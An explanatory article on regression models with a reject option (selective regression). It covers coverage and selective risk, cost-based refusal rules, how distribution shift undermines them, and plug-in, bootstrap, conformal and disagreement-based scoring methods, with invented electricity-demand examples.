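# Regression models that can refuse to predict, and when refusing helps under distribution shift

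## What does it mean for a regression model to refuse to predict?

A regression model predicts a number from a set of inputs. For example, it might predict tomorrow's peak electricity demand from the weather forecast, or a child's skeletal age from an X-ray of the hand. An ordinary regression model returns a number for every input, however unusual. A model with a reject option can instead return no prediction and leave the case to a person, another model or some default. Researchers use "refuse", "abstain" and "reject" for the same act. They call the field selective prediction, or selective regression when the outcome is a number.

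A regression model h takes an input x and predicts its outcome y. The usual measure of its error is squared loss, (y − h(x))². An error of 2 gives a loss of 4 and an error of 8 gives a loss of 64, so a few large errors can dominate the average loss, and refusing to predict on a few inputs can lower it a great deal. The best possible predictor under squared loss is the regression function, h\*(x) = E[Y | X = x], which is the mean outcome among all cases with the same input.

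A selective predictor is a pair (h, g). The predictor h produces a number, and the selection function g outputs 1 to issue it or 0 to refuse. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) explains that g usually compares a score with a threshold. In regression, a natural score is a reliability estimate, which estimates the squared error at the input x. The function g then issues the prediction when this estimate is below the threshold.

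Two quantities describe how such a pair performs. Coverage is the probability that the model answers:

φ(g) = P(g(X) = 1)

Selective risk is the average loss on the inputs it answers:

R(h, g) = E[(Y − h(X))² · g(X)] / φ(g)

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) uses the same two quantities for a model that predicts annual medical expenses, and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses them for forecasts.

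### Ten predictions

Suppose a model forecasts a town's peak demand in megawatts (MW) on ten winter days. The figures below are invented. The rows are sorted from the lowest reliability estimate to the highest, and the last two columns give coverage and selective risk if the model predicts only for that day and the days above it.

| Day | Reliability estimate | Prediction | Outcome | Squared error | Coverage | Selective risk |
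|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 51 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 54 | 53 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 47 | 49 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 61 | 61 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 6 | 58 | 56 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 9 | 52 | 55 | 9 | 0.6 | 3.17 |
| 7 | 12 | 66 | 65 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 20 | 63 | 67 | 16 | 0.8 | 4.50 |
| 9 | 30 | 70 | 64 | 36 | 0.9 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 45 | 74 | 82 | 64 | 1.0 | 13.60 |

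If the model predicts every day, the squared errors add up to 136 and average 13.6, a typical miss of about 3.7 MW. With a threshold of 25, the model refuses to predict on days 9 and 10. Coverage is then 8/10 = 0.8 and selective risk is 36/8 = 4.5, a typical miss of about 2.1 MW. The best threshold depends on c, the fixed loss for each refusal.

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. The risk does not always fall as the model refuses more. Lowering coverage from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the risk from 2.86 to 3.17, because the model refuses day 7, where its forecast is good, and keeps day 6, where its forecast is worse. A score that ranked the days by their actual errors would give a risk of 1.83 at coverage 0.6. Refusing days at random would leave the expected risk at 13.6 at any coverage. The curve therefore depends on both the accuracy of h and the quality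 of the ranking, and a low curve may be due more to one than the other.

People often summarize the curve by the area under it. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) interpret that area as the expected risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. They study classifiers, which predict categories, but the interpretation also applies to models that predict numbers. Averaging the last column gives about 4.0 for this model, compared with 3.4 for a perfect ranking of the same forecasts.

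### From cheques to regression

The reject option began with machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed a device that turned numerals printed in magnetic ink into electrical signals and had to identify the character from each signal. Smudged printing made some signals ambiguous. Chow gave separate weights to a misreading, a rejection and a correct reading, and derived the decision rule with the lowest expected loss. The weights could differ between misreadings, since taking a four for an asterisk may do less harm than taking it for a nine. In a second paper, published in 1970, Chow described how errors fall as rejections rise. The machine sent rejected characters to be rescanned or inspected by hand. Chow noted that any reject option also discards some readings that would have been correct, as happens to day 7 in the table. Agrawala's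 collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

Most later work was on classifiers. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, still called rejection in regression "extremely rarely considered", and Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, call it "comparatively unexplored". Part of the reason may be an identity that Denis and colleagues point out. If the outcome is 0 or 1, its variance at x equals h\*(x)(1 − h\*(x)), so a classifier with good probabilities already provides a measure of its own uncertainty. A demand forecast of 60 MW doesn't show whether the errors around it might run to 1 MW or to 10, so the modeller has to estimate that spread separately.

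### Refusing and giving a wide interval

A prediction interval is a pair of bounds, L(x) and U(x), meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability such as 95%. Its width helps the user judge a forecast, since 60 MW give or take 40 is less trustworthy than 60 MW give or take 3. But a user given the wider interval must still schedule power stations for something between 20 and 100 MW, whereas a refusal takes the case out of the automatic process. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues for a reject option on this ground. A guarantee that intervals contain the outcome is of limited use when a change in the data has made them too wide to inform a decision.

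A model can combine the two by refusing whenever the interval's width, U(x) − L(x), exceeds some limit. Rubi and Katz tested how well width identifies bad cases on 18 tabular datasets. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a wider interval than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Width scored 0.72 at identifying large errors in the point prediction, but only 0.38, worse than guessing, at identifying intervals that missed the outcome. Wide intervals miss less often because they cover more values, so refusing based on width discards many of the intervals most likely to contain the outcome.

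The 0.72 is the relevant figure for a selective predictor that issues only a number, and it makes width a usable score. One reason for this figure is that the point prediction in Rubi and Katz's setting always lies inside the interval, so the error cannot exceed the width when the interval contains the outcome. Width does worse on inputs unlike the training data, where an interval can be narrow and still miss the outcome.

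"Coverage" also means different things in the two literatures. For intervals, it is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. In selective prediction, it is the share of inputs for which the model makes a prediction, which is the only meaning used below.

### Noisy outcomes and unfamiliar inputs

A prediction can be unreliable because the outcome itself is hard to pin down, or because the model has seen too little data like the input. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, derive the distinction from a standard result about squared error. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of past days. The expected squared error at x is then a sum:

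expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of outcomes around h\*(x), and it causes error even for the best predictor. If temperature is the only input, a working Monday and a public holiday at 5 °C look identical, although the town uses different amounts of power on them. Adding the calendar as an input will help, but collecting more days of the same kind of data will not. Bias is the gap between the average prediction of the many models and h\*(x). A straight line has a large bias if demand rises in both cold and hot weather. Variance is the scatter of the models' predictions around their own average, and it tends to be large where training data are scarce.

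Hendrickx and colleagues call refusal because of noise or bias "ambiguity rejection" and refusal because of variance "novelty rejection". Much of the literature instead distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The two distinctions do not match exactly, because bias is epistemic but Hendrickx and colleagues group it with noise under ambiguity rejection. Ruggieri and Pugnana treat the choice of the wrong kind of model as a separate problem, with switching to another model as the remedy.

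Children were novel inputs for a sleep-stage classifier trained only on adults. Hendrickx and colleagues report that its accuracy was 77.7% on adults and 66.8% on children. A selection function that looked for inputs unlike the training data refused most of the children. Since about two thirds of the predictions for children were correct, refusing so many of them discarded many correct predictions along with the wrong ones.

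Hendrickx and colleagues describe ambiguity and novelty as mutually exclusive, but this seems to conflict with their own formula, which is a sum whose two terms can both be large at once. An unfamiliar input also doesn't always produce high variance. A regression tree predicts by averaging similar training cases, so for a day at 41 °C it will return roughly what it learned from the hottest days on record, whichever sample of years it was trained on. Trees trained on different samples would agree with one another and all be wrong. The formula counts that error as bias, though its cause is missing data. A score based on disagreement between models would not detect it.

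### When the data change

So far we have assumed that the days on which the model is used resemble the days in the training data. Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the data the model is used on. Distribution shift is any difference between them, Q(X, Y) ≠ P(X, Y). The difference can be in the distribution of inputs or in the distribution of outcomes given inputs, since these two together make up the joint distribution.

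Under covariate shift the inputs change and the relation between input and outcome does not:

Q(X) ≠ P(X), while Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X)

Suppose a demand model was trained on summers that never went above 35 °C, and a heatwave then reaches 41 °C. People use their air conditioning as they always would have at 41 °C, but the training data contain no day that hot. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls this kind of change "expansionary" because the inputs enter a region the model has never met, and distinguishes it from a "zoom-in" change, where the inputs concentrate in part of the familiar range. After a zoom-in change, the training data still contain evidence about every input that arrives, but they contain none about demand at 41 °C, so any prediction there depends on an assumption about how demand behaves above 35 °C.

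Concept drift is a change over time in the relation itself. For some times t and t + w,

P_t(Y | X) ≠ P_{t+w}(Y | X)

As households replace gas boilers with heat pumps, peak electricity demand on a −5 °C day rises from 60 MW to 65, then 70. This can happen even if temperatures are exactly the same as in earlier winters. Both kinds of change can also happen together, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls mixed drift.

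Terms vary between fields. Papers on stream learning, where data arrive one item after another and the model keeps updating, often call covariate shift "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y | X) "real drift". *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) equates virtual concept drift with covariate shift, and uses "distributional shift" only for real drift, which is narrower than the usual meaning. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) credits the term "concept drift" to Schlimmer and Granger in 1986 and applies it to any change in the source of the data, but not to random noise or to seasonal cycles known in advance. It also sorts changes by how they unfold over time. One source may replace another suddenly or gradually, a source may change in many small steps, as when heat pumps arrive house by house, or an old source may return.

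Žliobaitė saw little practical point in separating real from virtual drift. *What Changed?* (2026) argues that the distinction matters because real drift calls for retraining, whereas retraining after virtual drift wastes labelled data and can make a model's confidence estimates less accurate.

The ten winter days show why the distinction matters for a model that can refuse. If a harsh winter makes days like 9 and 10 half of all days instead of a fifth, and nothing else changes, the average squared error without refusals doubles from 13.6 to 27.25. With the threshold still at 25, selective risk stays at 4.5 and coverage drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If instead the weather is the same as before and heat pumps add 5 MW to every day's peak, the inputs don't change, so the reliability estimates don't either, and coverage stays at 0.8. But selective risk on the eight answered days rises from 4.5 to 37.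 The model also still refuses to predict day 9, although that forecast would have missed by only 1 MW, less than any of the eight it issues.

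## When is a refusal worth its cost?

A refusal avoids the loss from a bad prediction, but somebody still has to deal with the case, and that costs something too. The simplest way to compare the two is to charge a fixed loss c for every refusal, in the same units as the prediction loss. If demand is in megawatts and the loss is squared error, c = 4 makes a refusal as bad as a miss of 2 MW. The average cost per input is then

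C(h, g) = E[(Y − h(X))² · g(X) + c · (1 − g(X))]

The decision at one input doesn't affect the cost at any other, so the best g can treat each x separately. Issuing the prediction at x costs on average

r(x) = E[(Y − h(x))² | X = x]

and refusing costs c. The cheapest policy is therefore to refuse when r(x) > c and to predict when r(x) < c. When the two are equal, the choice makes no difference. A model that follows this policy pays the smaller amount at every input, so its average cost is E[min(r(X), c)]. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, call this the truncated loss. No selection function can do better with the same h.

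Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), makes the same comparison for classifiers. With a loss of 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the expected loss from naming the most probable class is 1 minus its probability, so the classifier should refuse when that probability is below 1 − c. Denis and colleagues derived the rule for regression. If h is the regression function h\*, then r(x) is the variance of the outcome at x, written σ²(x), and the model should refuse when σ²(x) > c. They also proved that as c rises, this ideal model never refuses more often and its selective risk never falls.

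The cost of a refusal can vary with the input. A refusal at night, when no engineer is on duty, may cost more than one at noon. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection*, allow for this and get the same rule, with c(x) in place of c.

The ideal rule does not depend on how common each input is. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, point this out for an artificial problem in which the mean outcome is 0.5x + 1 and the noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². With c = 1, the best model predicts only when x is between about −12.7 and −3.3. Their inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nearly all of them lie outside that range and coverage is about 0.0006. If the mean moved to −8, coverage would be almost 1 under the same rule. Covariate shift can therefore change coverage greatly without changing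 the ideal rule. A rule learned from data is less robust, because the training inputs determine where the model's estimates are accurate.

### Noise and the model's own error

The variance σ²(x) is the right quantity to compare with c only if h equals h\*, and a trained model never matches it exactly. For an imperfect h, the error is the sum of two parts, Y − h\*(x) and h\*(x) − h(x). When we square that sum, the cross term averages to zero, because Y − h\*(x) has mean zero at x. This leaves

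r(x) = σ²(x) + (h\*(x) − h(x))²

This is the earlier sum of noise, bias² and variance, but for a single trained model, so the model's own squared gap replaces bias² and variance.

Suppose that on public holidays the noise variance is 5 and the model predicts the mean perfectly, while on very cold days the noise variance is 1 and the model is 2 MW off the mean. Expected loss is 5 in both cases, so with c = 4 the model should refuse both. Li and colleagues observe that the selection function depends only on the sum of the noise variance and the model's squared error in the mean, but improving h requires knowing each separately.

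Franc and Paplham propose an alternative that separates them. Their model refuses when its expected regret, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, exceeds a set penalty. Under squared loss, the regret is the uncertainty about the mean outcome that remains after training. This model would predict on the holidays, since no predictor could do better there with the same inputs. In a simulation with cubic curves and 3,000 trials, it had lower average regret across coverage levels than a model that thresholds total uncertainty, whatever the size of the training set. This was expected, since the rule minimizes regret. If the user's loss includes the whole error, noise included, and each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, thresholding total uncertainty is still the right policy.

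Shift can change either part of the loss. For data from the new distribution Q,

r_Q(x) = σ²_Q(x) + (h\*_Q(x) − h(x))²

If heat pumps add 5 MW to demand at every temperature, h\* rises by 5 MW while h stays the same, so the squared gap grows from 0 to 25 at any input where the model used to predict the mean exactly. If households instead start charging cars at unpredictable hours, average demand may stay the same while σ² grows. Drift can also reduce the loss at some inputs, as it did on day 9 of the winter example. Under pure covariate shift, neither the squared gap nor σ² changes at any given x, but more inputs may fall where the gap is already large, as on the 41 °C day.

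*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses this distinction to explain why a model gets worse after a move, for example when an employment model trained in West Virginia is put to work in Maryland. The method introduces a third distribution of inputs, S, which contains only inputs that both states have. It then writes the change in average loss as a sum:

E_Q[r_Q] − E_P[r_P] = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + (E_S[r_Q] − E_S[r_P]) + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

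The middle bracket compares the two states on the same inputs, so it measures how the relation between inputs and outcome changes. The outer brackets measure the effect of a different mix of inputs. S must stay within the common range because West Virginia's data contain no evidence about r_P at inputs that never occur there. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies the same split to a classifier for tabular data.

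Only some of these changes matter for a model that can refuse. A reliability estimate fitted on the training data approximates r_P(x), but the correct decision depends on r_Q(x). The decision stays correct as long as both values are on the same side of c. For example, if the loss at some input rises from 1 to 3 and c = 4, the model should still predict there, even though its predictions are worse than before.

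### The break-even rule

Suppose a model that used to answer every input starts to refuse some of them. Its average cost changes by

P(refuse) × (c − mean loss on the refused inputs)

so refusing lowers total cost only if the mean loss on the refused inputs exceeds c. The losses on the other inputs drop out, because the model pays them either way.

Suppose 80 of 100 inputs have an expected loss of 1, the other 20 have an expected loss of 9, and c = 4. The selection function correctly flags the 20 high-loss inputs. After drift, the flagged inputs have an expected loss of 1, and 20 of the inputs that the model accepts have an expected loss of 9.

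| | Refused inputs | Answered inputs | Average cost if the model answers everything | Average cost with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 20 with loss 9 | 80 with loss 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| After drift | 20 with loss 1 | 60 with loss 1, 20 with loss 9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Before the drift, refusing lowers the cost by 5 on each of 20 inputs, which lowers the average cost by 1. After the drift, each refusal adds 3, which raises the average by 0.6. Coverage stays at 0.8 and the average loss of a model that never refuses stays at 2.6, so someone who monitored only those two numbers would miss the change.

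A wrong decision at x costs |r(x) − c| more than the right one. After the drift, the model wrongly refuses 20 inputs at a price of 3 each and wrongly answers 20 at a price of 5 each. That adds 0.6 and 1.0 to the best achievable cost of 1.6, which gives 3.2. Switching off the refusals would recover the 0.6, but recovering the rest takes a selection function that finds the new trouble spots. Denis and colleagues have a general formula of this kind, which compares any model with the ideal pair (h\*, g\*):

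excess cost = E[(h\*(X) − h(X))² · g(X)] + E[|σ²(X) − c| · 1{g(X) ≠ g\*(X)}]

The last factor is 1 where the two models make different decisions and 0 elsewhere. Mistakes about inputs close to the threshold c do little harm, so a rough reliability estimate can be good enough if few inputs lie near it.

Li and colleagues show that the cost is at most E[min(r(X), c)] plus the average absolute error of the reliability estimate. In the drifted example, the estimate is off by 8 on 40 of the 100 inputs, so the bound is 1.6 + 3.2 = 4.8, while the actual cost is 3.2. The bound is loose because it counts the full error in the estimate, whereas a wrong decision adds only the distance between r(x) and c to the actual cost.

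Errors in the estimates also undermine Chow's rule for classifiers. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that its single threshold does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated class probabilities are wrong. A separate threshold for each class did better on remote-sensing images.

A lower selective risk does not prove that refusing is worth its cost. Suppose the 20 flagged inputs each had a loss of 3 instead of 9. Refusing them would lower selective risk from 1.4 to 1 but raise total cost from 1.4 to 1.6, because each refusal replaces a loss of 3 with a cost of 4. Rejection quality, a measure that Hendrickx and colleagues describe, has the same problem. It compares the share of errors among refused cases with the share among all cases, so it can show that a model refuses worse cases than average, but not whether those cases are bad enough to justify the cost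 of refusing them.

Refusing every input costs exactly c per input, so c is another useful benchmark. Li and colleagues tested several methods on eight public regression datasets, with c = 2. Only their own combination, a neural network with a selection function based on similar past cases, had a lower cost than refusing everything on all eight. The training and test data came from the same source, so even without shift, a model with a reject option can do worse than refusing every input.

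Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studied a related condition for systems that rank items, such as film recommenders, where each decision is simply right or wrong. Accuracy on the answered cases never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones". An inversion zone is a band of confidence where the system is more accurate than it is across all cases above the band. Day 7 of the winter example is one.

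On film ratings split by date, Doku used the number of past observations as the confidence score. As the threshold rose, accuracy fell at three steps, the same number as with random refusals. Old ratings can be plentiful but out of date, just as the flagged inputs in the table reflect where the errors used to be. With scores based on recency or on disagreement between several models, accuracy fell at only one or two steps. These are small counts from one dataset, so the advantage of the alternatives is uncertain. They also don't show whether refusing was worthwhile, which depends on c.

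### Fixing a cost, a risk limit or a minimum coverage

Some users can't assign a cost to a refusal. In a study of classifiers, Franc and colleagues compare three ways to state the goal. In the cost-based model, the user sets the refusal cost c and the selective predictor minimizes total cost. In the bounded-improvement model, the user sets a limit on selective risk and the predictor maximizes coverage within it. In the bounded-abstention model, the user sets a minimum coverage and the predictor minimizes selective risk. Franc and colleagues credit the last two models to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, who worked them out for two classes and a limited kind of rule.

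Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to a rule that predicts when r(x) is below a threshold and refuses when it is above. The reason applies to regression too. Suppose a model answers an input with an expected loss of 9 and refuses an equally common one with an expected loss of 1. Swapping the two decisions would leave coverage unchanged and lower both the selective risk and the total cost. So an optimal rule can always accept inputs in increasing order of r(x), and the formulations differ only in where they set the threshold. This also holds for an imperfect h, provided r(x) is the expected loss of that h.

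If many inputs have exactly the threshold value of r(x), the rule may have to pick among them at random. This happens with the 100 inputs before the drift:

| What the user sets | Share of the 20 hard inputs answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal cost of 4 | none | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Selective risk of at most 2 | 4/7 | 0.91 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
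| Coverage of at least 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.90 | 1.89 | 2.10 |

With a risk limit of 2, the model answers more than half of the inputs whose expected loss is 9. The limit applies to the average, so low losses on the 80 easy inputs offset some very poor predictions. Answering a random subset of the hard inputs would minimize total cost only if each refusal cost exactly 9, so a user who sets this limit implicitly sets the refusal cost at 9. Franc and Prusa derive an explicit relation between the refusal cost and the risk limit for classifiers in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* describes minimizing risk at sufficient coverage and maximizing coverage at a target risk as equivalent. Both rank the inputs the same way, but a user still has to know which threshold a given target implies.

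The formulations also behave differently under shift. The threshold in the cost-based model is always c, but the other two depend on the distribution. Suppose covariate shift raises the share of hard inputs from 20% to 50% and each model keeps its old rule. The cost-based rule is still optimal, although it now refuses half of the inputs. The rule tuned to a risk limit of 2 now has a selective risk of 3.9. To get back to 2, it would have to answer only one in seven of the hard inputs. The rule tuned to a coverage of 0.9 now answers 75% of inputs.

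Researchers disagree about whether users can more easily state a cost for refusing or a refusal rate. Cheng and colleagues argue that the cost is usually easier. Denis and colleagues call the cost hard to interpret, because it controls neither the error nor the refusal rate, and the model may refuse almost everything. They fix the refusal rate instead, which makes the threshold a quantile of σ²(X). For a refusal rate of 20%, the threshold is the value that σ²(X) exceeds on 20% of inputs. Given an estimate of σ²(x), the modeller can set this threshold using only unlabelled inputs, which are usually easy to collect. Franc and colleagues add that a cost is hard to state when refusals and errors are measured in different units, such as staff hours and megawatts.

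Much of this disagreement seems to be about different situations. If a utility can buy an expert forecast for any day at a known price, it knows the cost of a refusal, c. If it instead relies on one engineer who can review only two days in ten, the model must predict the other eight, a minimum coverage of 0.8. A model that refused five days in ten because each refusal was worth c would leave the engineer with a backlog.

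### Errors within a tolerance

Squared error is a poor description of some problems. An investor may buy an option that pays out only if a share price ends up within a given range, and then a near miss is as bad as a wild one. Loeffel, Lemaire and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Prediction Cost of Drift Handling Algorithms by Abstaining*, use a cost for such cases, based on a tolerance ε:

- 0 if the model predicts and |Y − h(x)| ≤ ε
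- 1 if the model predicts and |Y − h(x)| > ε
- c if the model refuses

The refusal cost, d, is now on a scale where a miss has a loss of 1. The expected loss of a prediction is the probability that it misses the band, so the model should refuse when that probability exceeds d. The best prediction also changes. If demand will be either 50 or 70 MW with equal probability and ε = 2 MW, the mean of 60 MW always misses, while a forecast of 50 MW is right half the time.

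Loeffel and colleagues argue that refusal costs above 1/2 need no consideration, and they choose never to refuse in that range. Their proof treats the problem as having two classes, "inside the band" and "outside the band". A classifier that knows the true probabilities can always name the more probable class, so it is wrong at most half the time, and refusing at a cost above 1/2 would then never help it.

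The bound doesn't carry over, because a regression model cannot predict the class "outside". It has to predict a number, and it avoids the loss only if the outcome is within ε of that number. Suppose Y is uniform on [0, 10] and ε = 1. The band around any prediction is at most 2 wide, so even the best prediction misses with probability 0.8. Refusing at a cost of 0.7 therefore saves 0.1 on average. Even with normally distributed noise, the best prediction misses more than half the time when ε is less than about 0.67 standard deviations.

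In Loeffel and colleagues' own example, the refusal cost is well above 1/2. An investor who buys an option gains €10 if the price ends up in the range and loses €1 if it doesn't, and one who stays out breaks even. Compared with a correct prediction, a miss is €11 worse and staying out is €10 worse, so if a miss costs 1, a refusal costs 10/11, or about 0.91. The investor should still stay out whenever the chance of success is below 1 in 11. An investor who never refused when the refusal cost was above 1/2 would buy those options too, and lose money on them on average.

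They also make a weaker claim, that refusing can never improve some algorithms when the refusal cost is above 1/2. This is true at any positive cost, since refusing cannot improve a model that never misses. Even in a real two-class problem, the limit of 1/2 applies only to a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Loeffel and colleagues study models whose data drift, and such a model can be wrong far more than half the time. If it keeps forecasting 60 MW after demand has settled between 64 and 66 MW, every forecast misses a band of ε = 2, and refusing would be better at any cost below 1.

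## How does a model learn which inputs to refuse?

The ideal rule compares the expected loss r(x) with the refusal cost c, but nobody can observe r(x), and training data usually contain only one outcome per input from which to estimate it. If a model's forecast for one cold Monday was off by only 1 MW, the model may be reliable on such days or may have been lucky. The selection function g therefore has to rely on patterns across many inputs. Nearly all methods assume that the training data and the data in use come from the same distribution P, but they use this assumption at different steps, so a shift makes them fail in different ways.

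### Estimating the error directly

The simplest approach is to train a second regression model to predict the squared error of the first. Denis and colleagues call this a plug-in method, because it puts estimates in place of the unknown quantities in the ideal rule. Suppose the model should refuse a share q of inputs. The procedure is:

1. Fit h to n labelled cases.
2. Compute the squared residual (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² for each case.
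3. Fit a second model, v, that predicts the squared residual from x.
4. Compute v on N further inputs without outcomes, and find the value that v exceeds on a share q of them.
5. Refuse a new input if v(x) exceeds this value.

With q = 0.2 and 500 unlabelled days, 100 of those days lie above the threshold. A nearest-neighbour model can give many inputs the same score, and then no threshold splits them in the right proportion. Denis and colleagues break these ties by adding a tiny random number to each score. A user who knows c can skip step 4 and compare v(x) with c.

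The refusal rate differs from q by at most a constant times 1/√N on average, whatever the distribution and however bad v is. The guarantee on cost is weaker. The cost approaches that of the ideal model only if h and v both converge to the true mean and variance as n grows. For nearest-neighbour models with d input variables, the excess cost is at most of the order of

n^(−2/(d+2)) + (log n)^(α+1) · n^(−(α+1)/(d+2)) + N^(−1/2)

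The terms come from errors in h, in v and in the threshold. α is larger when fewer inputs have a variance close to the threshold. Halving the first term takes 4 times as much data with two input variables and about 11 times as much with five.

Steps 3 and 4 both rely on the same-distribution assumption. In step 3, v learns how large errors are under P, and in step 4, the unlabelled inputs have to resemble the inputs the model receives in use. After a covariate shift, recomputing the threshold on recent inputs would restore the refusal rate but would not make v more accurate.

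Denis and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. With random forests for both h and v, refusing half of the cases halved the mean squared error. On a smaller dataset about chemicals that are toxic to fish, support vector machines did worse, and their error did not fall steadily as they refused more cases. When the researchers kept the predictions but estimated v with a random forest, the error did fall, so the problem was probably the ranking by v.

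Squared residuals include the model's own error as well as noise, so v can estimate r(x) even when h is imperfect. But this works only if the residuals come from cases that h has not seen. For example, a model that copies the outcome of the single nearest training case has a residual of zero on all its training data, so v would be zero everywhere. Li and colleagues avoid this by computing the losses on a separate validation set. Their estimate at x is a weighted average of those losses, with more weight on cases similar to x:

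v(x) = Σ k(x, xᵢ) · (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))² / Σ k(x, xᵢ)

where k measures similarity.

Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, extend the plug-in method to models that predict a whole distribution. Let F(u) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most u. They measure error with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares F with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. If F is the true distribution, the expected score is

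Ent(F) = ∫ F(u)(1 − F(u)) du

and the ideal model refuses when this exceeds a threshold. For a normal distribution it equals about 0.56 standard deviations, so it ranks inputs just as the variance does. Other shapes can change the order. Suppose a factory has a 10% chance of starting up and adding 20 MW to demand on one day, while on another day demand is equally likely to take either of two values 10 MW apart. The variances are 36 and 25, but the entropies are 1.8 and 2.5. A model that refuses one of the two days would refuse the first under squared loss and the second under this score.

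The remaining steps are the same as before, including the threshold from unlabelled data and its guarantee. But Dombry and Zaoui compute the entropy from the estimated distribution, not from residuals, so if that distribution is too narrow, the score is too low.

### Bootstrap and conformal scores

Other scores use the spread of several trained models. Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, propose one based on the bootstrap. They draw about √n random samples with replacement from the n training cases (30 samples for 900 cases) and fit a model to each. They approximate the distribution of the error at x by combining the spread of the models' predictions there with estimates of noise and bias. The score is either the variance of this distribution or the distance between its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

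They compared it with the width of conformal prediction intervals, which get their size from errors on held-out data. In the version they used, the modeller splits the training data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out one part, and records each case's error under the model trained without it. The interval at x combines the five models' predictions at x with all the recorded errors. In the standard form, those errors are the same for every x, so the width varies only because the five models disagree more at some inputs than at others. A simpler version with a single model gives every input the same width, so it cannot rank inputs. The guarantee that 95% of the intervals contain the outcome therefore doesn't make the width a good score for deciding which inputs to refuse.

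Pugnana and colleagues tested these methods on 69 tabular datasets, with gradient-boosted trees as the regression model. At a target coverage of 50%, bootstrap variance reduced the mean squared error by 45.6% on average, and the plug-in method by 10.8%. At 75%, the bootstrap scores beat all the alternatives, including conformal width, by a statistically significant margin.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the plug-in method. It came within five points of its target coverage in only about 41% of experiments, compared with roughly 90% or more for the others, and Pugnana and colleagues counted runs that fell short as no improvement. If the plug-in method also succeeded in about 41% of runs at the 50% target, its average reduction in the successful runs was about 26%, still well below the bootstrap's.

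They blame the failures on overfitting, which makes the variance estimate v inaccurate. But Denis and colleagues' result implies that an inaccurate v alone cannot make the refusal rate miss its target. The cause may instead be ties in v. If boosted trees fit a small training set almost perfectly, the residuals are all close to zero and v may be nearly constant. The method has a random tie-breaker for this situation, but Pugnana and colleagues' description leaves it out. The coverage problem largely disappeared in a variant that computed residuals by cross-validation.

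Both the bootstrap and the conformal method assume that errors on held-out or resampled data resemble the errors the model will make in use, and both set their threshold using calibration inputs drawn from P. Good results on held-out data are weak evidence of how the scores will rank inputs after a shift.

### Refusing where good models disagree

Disagreement between models can also support a guarantee about individual predictions. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider a class of regression models, such as all linear models, in *Pointwise Tracking the Optimal Regression Function*. Let h be the model in the class with the lowest training error and h_best the one with the lowest expected error under P. Their method refuses wherever h_best might differ from h by a tolerance ε or more.

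The modeller cannot identify h_best but can narrow down the candidates. Suppose that, with high probability, the training error and expected error of every model in the class are within a factor s of each other. Writing R̂ for training error and R for expected error,

R̂(h_best) ≤ s · R(h_best) ≤ s · R(h) ≤ s² · R̂(h)

The middle step holds because no model in the class has a lower expected error than h_best. If h has a training error of 4 and s² = 1.1, then h_best must be among the models with a training error of at most 4.4. The selection function issues a prediction at x only if all of those models are within ε of h(x), so every prediction it issues is within ε of h_best(x).

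There may be infinitely many such models, but for a class like the linear one, two extra fits are enough. The modeller refits the model so that its prediction at x has to equal h(x) + ε, and again with h(x) − ε. If both fits push the training error above the limit, no candidate differs from h by ε or more at x. For linear regression there is an exact formula, which simplifies to

|h_best(x) − h(x)| ≤ √((s² − 1) · S · x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ)

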